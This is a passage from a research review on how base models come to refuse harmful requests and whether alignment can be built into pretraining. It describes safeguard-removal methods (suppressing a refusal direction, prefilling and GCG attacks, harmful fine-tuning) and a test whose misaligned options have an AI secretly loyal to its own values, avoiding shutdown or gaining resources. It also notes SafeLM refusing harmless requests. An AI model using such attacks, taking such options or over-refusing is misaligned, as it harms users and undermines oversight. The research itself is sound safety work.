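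These results partly answer the earlier question of how often a base model produces a safe answer for its judge to select. But Kissane and colleagues recorded only one answer per request, generated by taking the model's most likely tokens. The 48% rate therefore means that the model refused about half of the requests by default. It might almost never refuse the other half, however many answers are sampled. Sharpening could then entrench refusal for the first half and the lack of refusal for the second.

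### Recognising harm and refusing

Researchers have also looked for the origins of refusal inside models. A model reading a prompt computes long lists of numbers called activations, and each list can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* identified one direction in that space for each of 13 chat models. Moving the activations along this direction made a model refuse even harmless requests, and suppressing the direction stopped the model from refusing harmful ones.

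Kissane and colleagues found that this direction had a similar role in the Qwen and Gemma base models. Suppressing it almost eliminated their refusals. Strengthening it made the base models refuse more than 88% of harmful requests, even when the direction came from the chat version. In these two models, chat training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that had already formed during pretraining.

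LLaMA 1 was different. The base model bluntly refused about half of the harmful requests, while its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. Suppressing the direction didn't stop the base model from refusing, and strengthening the base model's own direction often produced incompetent refusals. Chat training may have given this model a largely new way of refusing. LLaMA 1 was also a weaker model and sometimes repeated the request, which could explain some of the difference.

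A single direction is probably too simple a picture in any case. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes several directions that produce refusals in different styles. *SafeEvo* instead traces refusal to a sparse circuit, a set of connected components with less than 1% of a model's parameters. Researchers could extract such circuits from base models, and the circuits alone refused every harmful request in a new test set. (A circuit that refused everything would get the same score, so the figure needs to be read with the refusal rate on harmless requests.)

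A model can also recognise harm without refusing. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent harmfulness and refusal as distinct concepts. According to *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), a model's representation of moral content forms in pretraining and survives alignment, which rotates it once by about 40 degrees and doesn't change it further. Moral judgement uses more of this representation than refusal does, since refusal uses only the part concerned with harm.

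This helps explain why models without safety training judged answers fairly well in the ALMA and ICM experiments. *AlphaAlign* likewise attributes its method's speed to a latent understanding of safety. For self-alignment, the harder step may be getting a model to act on what it recognises.

### Chatbot text in pretraining data

Another possible explanation is that recent base models learned these behaviors from examples in their pretraining data. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people have posted many of its answers online, including refusals, and developers have begun to add instruction data to pretraining on purpose.

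Kissane and colleagues raised this possibility themselves, and commenters on their post added details. Qwen2's developers reported using text generated by earlier Qwen models and "high-quality multi-task instruction data" in pretraining. Qwen 1.5's developers may have done something similar, but that is a guess. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, which could also make harmful answers less likely.

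Liu, Chen and colleagues (*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, 2025) found signs of instruction data in the behaviour of base models. They gave six base models 500 maths questions and used GPT-4o-mini to classify whether each response answered the question or continued the text. The Qwen2.5 models answered every question without a template. DeepSeek-V3-Base, which DeepSeek used to build R1-Zero, answered least often, and they call it "a nearly pure base model".

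Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% across five maths benchmarks when the prompt contained only the question, and 23.8% when it also included four worked examples, which usually help base models. Because its developers are known to have used data from chat models in pretraining, Liu and colleagues suspect that they pretrained it on questions joined directly to their answers. If so, the model is "already SFT-like" before alignment. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) similarly attributes the ability of Qwen2.5 base models to follow instructions to synthetic pretraining data, and warns that these models may not represent base models in general.

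Both papers are about reasoning, and a model could learn to answer maths questions from such data without learning to refuse anything. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) searched the training text itself for a different behaviour, the stock phrases chatbots use to deny being conscious. The study used two families of small models whose training data is public. The phrases were common in the dialogues used for SFT but almost absent from the pretraining text, even though one of the pretraining collections included chatbot transcripts. Stray transcripts may therefore be too rare to teach a model such habits, which would make deliberately added instruction data the more likely source. But the models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and refusals could have a different origin.

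Chatbot text can't fully explain why base models refuse harmful requests, because LLaMA 1 refused about half of them even though its web data dates from before ChatGPT. Pythia, which was trained on an even older collection, refused some too. Models can also learn to refuse from ordinary writing, in which people decline requests. The newer models seem to have gained a fluent, chatbot-like style of refusal and an internal mechanism closer to that of their chat versions.

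Wen and colleagues faced a similar objection to their self-generated labels. They replied that the Llama base models scored close to chance when asked directly, that they changed the format of two of the benchmarks, and that the data for their Claude experiment wasn't in the model's pretraining text. This makes it unlikely that the models had memorised the answers, but they may still have learned from chatbot transcripts which answers people consider harmless.

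Claims of alignment from scratch therefore depend on the base model. Developers may use no output from an aligned model themselves but start with a base model that was pretrained on plenty of it. Dromedary has one of the stronger claims, because it started from a LLaMA model whose pretraining data predates ChatGPT. I-SHEEP's main results come from Qwen-1.5, and AlphaAlign-Zero started from Qwen2.5-3B, which belongs to the family that Liu and colleagues found suspicious. Instruction data in pretraining might also explain why I-SHEEP's first round worked so much better with Qwen-1.5 than with Llama 3, though nobody has shown this. Repeating these experiments on a model with public pretraining data, such as OLMo 2, would better test what a base model can do alone.

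### Alignment in the first few tokens

Alignment may rely mostly on a base model's existing ability to refuse. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then made the base versions of Llama and Gemma start their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" and continue freely. This opening alone made them behave almost as safely as chat models, cutting the rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma.

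Conversely, when an answer had already begun with harmful content, the chat models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%. For a given harmful answer, the chat and base models differed mainly in how they predicted its first few tokens. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

They blame the way developers collect training data. People who write examples for SFT don't naturally write an answer that begins by helping a criminal and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever writes a harmful opening, so it can't learn from the reward how to recover from one. A self-alignment loop should have the same problem, since it also trains on the model's own complete answers and a judge would have little reason to prefer one that started badly.

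Alignment is shallow partly because of the training method, and better training can deepen it. Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that started harmful and then turned into refusals, and it resisted several common attacks better. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of DPO training, which suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as ordinary DPO.

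Models may also still detect harmful content after they have stopped refusing to produce it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the internal signs of harmfulness grow clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. These signs appear mainly at the special tokens that mark the start of an assistant's turn, and much less in the text of the answer. Šekrst similarly noticed that, without their chat template, aligned models lost most of their trained way of describing themselves and again behaved much like base models.

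### The pull back towards pretraining

Further training can undo alignment quickly. Qi and colleagues found that six small updates on harmful examples raised the attack success rate for Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 87.9%. The updates changed the first few tokens of the answers most.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that this happens because pretraining uses so much more data than alignment. They compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. If |*D*| is the size of a dataset and Δ is how much further the model moves from it during later training, then roughly

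$$|D_{\text{pretraining}}|\;\Delta_{\text{pretraining}} \;\approx\; |D_{\text{alignment}}|\;\Delta_{\text{alignment}}.$$

Šekrst gives the example of about 4 trillion tokens of pretraining and 0.6 billion of SFT. With those sizes, later training would disturb what the model learned in SFT almost 7,000 times as much as what it learned in pretraining. We shouldn't take this number literally, because the derivation assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution and that the model learns all its datasets together, whereas in practice it learns them one after another.

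Two sets of experiments support the general idea. In one, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama base models in stages and compared how hard it was to train a model forward to the next stage or back to an earlier one. Going back was easier in all 27 comparisons, but on the safety data the difference in training loss was below 0.01 in six of nine cases.

In the other set of experiments, Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on a smaller number of unsafe ones. The models trained on the most safe answers started out safest, but they lost their safety fastest and ended up less safe than the others. The decline then slowed, as we would expect if the models had nearly returned to their pretraining behaviour. Safety also fell faster in larger models and in those with more pretraining. If this holds at the scale of current systems, adding more alignment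 data of the same kind won't make a model's safety durable, which is one reason to try changing the pretraining data instead.

It's an open question how well a self-aligned base model's alignment would survive later training. Qi and colleagues studied official chat models, and Ji and colleagues fine-tuned base models on existing datasets, so neither group tested a model that had written its own alignment data. Such a model's alignment might be more durable, because its training answers are closer to what it would have written anyway, which leaves less for later training to undo. It would also fall back on whatever tendency to refuse it had as a base model. But its refusals could be especially shallow. For example, training that disturbed Dromedary's stock opening phrase might remove much of its safety.

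To test fairly which kind of alignment weakens first, researchers could align two copies of the same base model, one with its own data and the other conventionally, until both were equally safe. They could then train both copies on the same harmless tasks and test their safety at intervals. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* has already shown that such training can weaken refusals in conventionally aligned models.

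## Experiments that put alignment into pretraining

Self-alignment usually starts from an existing base model. Some researchers have instead changed the pretraining data, then checked how much of the effect remained after later training. In theory, the result of preference training depends on the reference model, and some base models have picked up chatbot habits from text that nobody planned as alignment data. If researchers choose that text themselves and keep the later training the same, they can measure how much the base model affects the result.

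Three projects from 2026 provide most of the evidence on putting alignment into pretraining. None of them went on to self-align its base models, so any conclusions about self-alignment are inferences.

### Reading about well-behaved AI

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed mainly in their training text about AI. Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of longer and higher-quality text in a stage called midtraining. One version used the web text unchanged. For another, the researchers used a blocklist to remove documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent machines badly, about 9% of the pretraining data, and replaced them with repeats of other documents. Two more versions kept all the web text and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems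 in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved well in one version's documents and badly in the other's.

The test consists of 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its own successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own values. The misaligned option always offers some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. For 2,671 of the scenarios, the researchers generated thousands of documents about AI systems in similar situations, including news articles, research papers and science fiction. They generated none for the other 1,503, so those scenarios show whether the effect spreads beyond the situations in the documents.

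The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The last two columns cover only the scenarios with matching documents.

| What the model read about AI | Base model, matching documents | Base model, no matching documents | After post-training | After post-training, told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged web text | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
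| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% | 9.3% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues point out that the documents they added often describe an AI that considers the misaligned action and rejects it, whereas the model trained on filtered data had read almost nothing about such choices.

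The evidence that bad examples do harm is less clear. A model that guessed would choose the misaligned option half the time, so the base models in the first and third rows weren't far from guessing. After post-training, the model that had read about badly behaved AI was better aligned than the one trained on unchanged web text. Early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for later training to target, but Tice and colleagues have no firm explanation. When they added the bad examples only in midtraining or just after it, the misalignment rate stayed at about 45% after post-training, higher than for unchanged web text.

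Every version received the same post-training, SFT on 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO, which brought the best and worst models closer together. Before post-training, the odds of an aligned choice were about eight times as high for the model in the last row as for the one in the first. Afterwards, they were about three and a half times as high. These ratios are rough because the prompts for base and chat models differed slightly. The starting point still mattered after post-training, but less than it would have if both models had reached the exact optimum of the penalised objective under the same reward, which would have kept the ratio at eight.

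### When to add the text and what it costs

Developers may not need to pretrain a new model to get most of this benefit. Tice and colleagues trained a finished base model on another billion tokens, half of them from documents about well-behaved AI. Its misalignment rate fell to 0.9%, then rose to 15.2% after post-training. The model trained on such documents throughout pretraining had a higher rate before post-training (9.2%) but a slightly lower one afterward (13.2%). A base model's score therefore did not reliably predict how aligned the finished chat model would be.

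Adding the documents throughout pretraining lowered the average score on seven capability benchmarks from 49% to 45%. Accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 66% to 55%, while the IFEval score didn't change. Adding the documents late reduced the average by only two points. Tice and colleagues consider these losses minor, but they trained each version only once, so they couldn't measure how much scores vary between identical runs.

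Adding fiction with kind AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, worked much less well than adding documents based on test scenarios. Results on scenarios without matching documents show that the effect wasn't just memorisation, but those scenarios still came from the same AI safety literature and had the same two-choice format. A model could learn which answer people expect from an AI in such questions without behaving that way when it has tools and a long task to complete.

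Ordinary chat models can also do well on this test. OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time without a system prompt, close to the best model in the table. OLMo 2 7B scored 7.7% when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, slightly better than the 9.3% in the table. These models had different pretraining and did much better on maths, so we can't tell why they scored well. But a developer can reach a low rate without this particular set of documents.

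The misalignment rate also measures something different from an attack success rate. The scenarios test for deception, power-seeking and similar behaviour, whereas the safety examples used in post-training mostly dealt with harmful requests from users. The comparison favours pretraining because only the pretraining documents targeted the tested behaviour. We would need separate tests to know whether the better-aligned models were any harder to persuade to help with a crime.

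### Safety labels in the pretraining text

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that surveyed 32 open models, did test resistance to harmful requests in *Beyond Safe Data*. They argue that cleaning the pretraining data isn't enough, because a model can work out how to cause harm from harmless text.

They showed this with a 135-million-parameter model and an invented set of medical facts. Stating that a drug leads to heart failure is acceptable, since a patient may need to know about side effects, but naming the drug when someone asks how to cause heart failure is harmful. The researchers removed every harmful statement from the pretraining data and later trained the model to refuse requests for such statements.

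The model still named the right drug in 31% of prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's answer. After fine-tuning on harmless questions, the rate rose to 43%. The model had evidently learned to reverse the remaining statements. Removing every mention of a harmful outcome nearly stopped these failures, but accuracy on acceptable questions fell from 73% to 54%.

Their alternative, Safety Reflection Pretraining, keeps the text and adds labels to it. A program cuts each document into segments of up to about 100 words, and a small safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, labels each segment as safe or unsafe. An unsafe label also gives the type of harm and is followed by a marker that ends the text. The model learns to predict these labels along with the words. When it later writes an answer, it labels each segment and stops after an unsafe one. In the medical world, the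 method cut the two failure rates to 7.6% and 2.2% with no loss of accuracy.

In the main experiment, Li and colleagues pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, then ran SFT on a mixture of instructions that included safety examples. They compared models with labels in pretraining, in SFT, in both or in neither. The table shows attack success rates, with GPT-5.4-mini judging whether each answer complied with the harmful request.

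| Where the labels appeared | Prefilling attack | GCG attack on DirectHarm4 | GCG attack on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.2% | 21.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 22.4% | 60.2% |
| SFT only | 17.7% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Both | 7.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

Labels in pretraining gave no clear protection unless they also appeared in SFT. On the prefilling attack, adding labels only in SFT produced more than four-fifths of the total improvement. Adding them to pretraining as well produced the rest, cutting the remaining attack success by more than half.

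The second row matters most for anyone choosing a base model, because it shows that a safer base model doesn't guarantee a safer chat model, even when the SFT data includes safety examples. Before SFT, attacks that prompted the base models to complete harmful text succeeded 2.9% of the time against the model pretrained with labels and 9.9% of the time against the ordinary one. Ordinary SFT then removed that advantage, which Li and colleagues attribute to the difference in format between the pretraining data and the SFT data.

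### Recognising unsafe content

Pretraining with labels also made the model better at judging whether answers were safe. Its recall, the share of unsafe answers it identified as unsafe, was 80.4% when the labels appeared only in SFT and 91.2% when they appeared in both stages. Precision, the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that were correct, fell from 97.8% to 94.9%.

This could help a self-alignment loop. But the unsafe answers in this test mostly came from another model, Qwen2-72B, and a model might find its own failures harder to spot.

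Pretraining with labels helped at all four model sizes that Li and colleagues tested, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. But models that saw labels only in SFT improved quickly at recognising unsafe content as size increased, so a large model might gain less from labels in pretraining.

The labels had little effect on usefulness. The average score on six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks fell from 47.6% to 46.8%, and the share of ordinary requests that received a helpful answer rose from 93.7% to 96.0%. This suggests the labels did not cause over-refusal, although ordinary requests are an easier test than harmless requests that look dangerous.

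Later fine-tuning could still break the protection. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the attack success rate was 79.5%. The rate was 7% when the provider also mixed about 30 of the original SFT examples into the new data and made every answer begin with the marker that opens a safety label, but anyone who downloads the weights can skip both precautions.

### Passing safety to another model

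Pretraining is expensive, so Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, tried to copy its benefits from one model to another. By "native safety" they mean safety that a model learns in pretraining and keeps through later fine-tuning. Their teacher model was SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers had rewritten unsafe web documents as safer text, refusal dialogues and educational articles before pretraining.

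In the main experiment, the model that learns from SafeLM, called the student, was SmolLM2-1.7B, which has the same architecture but had ordinary pretraining. The student writes an answer to a prompt from SafeLM's pretraining data. At each position *l*, SafeLM reads what the student has written so far and gives its own probabilities for the next token. Training moves the student's probabilities, *p_l*, towards SafeLM's, *q_l*, by minimising

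$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_l D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_l\,\|\,q_l)\Big]+(1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{util}}.$$

The second term, ℓ_util, is ordinary SFT loss on instruction and safety data, which helps the student remain a useful assistant. The researchers set α to 0.7. As in self-alignment, the student learns from its own answers, but another model judges them token by token.

The table shows average attack success on four sets of harmful requests, before and after fine-tuning on grade-school maths problems. Usefulness is average accuracy on four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

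| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM-1.7B, ordinary safety training | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, ordinary safety training | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, taught by SafeLM on its own answers | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, taught on SafeLM's answers | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary safety training | 0.6% | 18.7% | 51.3% |
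| Llama 3.2 3B, taught by SafeLM on its own answers | 1.7% | 11.6% | 51.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary safety training | 0.5% | 16.7% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, taught by SafeLM on its own answers | 0.4% | 11.9% | 54.5% |

The first two rows compare different base models after the same safety training. Both were fairly safe at first, and the large difference appeared only after the maths fine-tuning. Testing only before that fine-tuning would have missed most of what safety pretraining contributed.

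But SafeLM's low rates may partly reflect its weakness as an assistant. It scored 26.6% on MMLU, a test with four options per question, which is barely better than guessing. Li and colleagues also found that it refused harmless requests, such as one for a nappy advertisement. When they fine-tuned it on harmful examples, its attack success rate rose above 75%. The two base models may also differ in ways unrelated to safety, such as the amount of training text.

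SmolLM2 kept its usefulness and gained much of SafeLM's resistance to the maths fine-tuning, but only when it learned from its own answers. Imitating SafeLM's answers made it equally safe at first, but that safety didn't last. Shang and colleagues explain that SafeLM's answers rarely contain the mistakes SmolLM2 makes, so SmolLM2 gets no correction for them. Learning from its own answers wasn't enough when the teacher had received its safety training only after pretraining; SmolLM2's attack success rate was then 15.8% after the maths fine-tuning.

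The benefit was smaller for the Llama models, which divide text into different tokens. Comparing the two models' probabilities therefore required matching up stretches of text first. A cruder method that compared tokens by position left the 3B model less safe after fine-tuning than ordinary safety training did.

Shang and colleagues also used SafeLM to train a model that reads images. After this model was fine-tuned on science questions, attacks on it succeeded 8.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for the same model with ordinary safety training. SafeLM handles only text, so its influence extended to a different kind of model.

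Resistance to deliberately harmful fine-tuning transferred poorly. When 10% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, attacks succeeded 51.0% of the time against the SmolLM2 model taught by SafeLM and 57.4% of the time against the one with ordinary safety training. At 20% or more, the two models had about the same attack success rate. SafeLM's own rate was much lower, at 23.2% when 20% of the examples were harmful.

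In the main safety tests, no attacker rewrote the harmful requests for each model, and the usefulness benchmarks wouldn't show whether the students had also learned to refuse harmless requests. It is also unclear whether the main student started as a base model, because the paper describes it as an ordinary pretrained model but an appendix lists the initial model as SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, a chat model.

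### What a self-alignment loop might keep or lose

Self-alignment could preserve the effects of pretraining better than the training in these experiments did. Tice and colleagues trained all their models on the same conversations, which made the models more alike. In a self-alignment loop, a base model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI would probably write answers that reflect better behavior, and then be trained on those answers.

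Labels inside the text could also survive, because a model pretrained with them might keep writing them. But if the model stops in the middle of a harmful answer, a filter that scores helpfulness would probably reject the fragment as incomplete. The model would then learn neither to give the harmful answer nor to refuse properly.

It is hard to predict from models of this size what would happen in larger systems. Ji and colleagues found that larger models had a stronger tendency to revert towards their pretraining, so a better base model could matter more there. But the projects used lighter post-training than major developers do. Tice and colleagues left out reinforcement learning, and Li and colleagues used only half of their SFT data so that it wouldn't obscure the effect of pretraining. Heavier post-training might weaken that effect.

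Even if such a loop worked, it wouldn't strictly be alignment from scratch, because aligned models, including GPT-5 Mini, wrote the documents about AI behaviour, and a classifier trained for safety supplied the labels.

Tice and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers could test this directly by running the same self-alignment loop on all four base models and measuring attack success, over-refusal and the scenario scores. At 6.9 billion parameters, the models might be poor judges of their own answers, so the experiment would also need a version with an outside judge.
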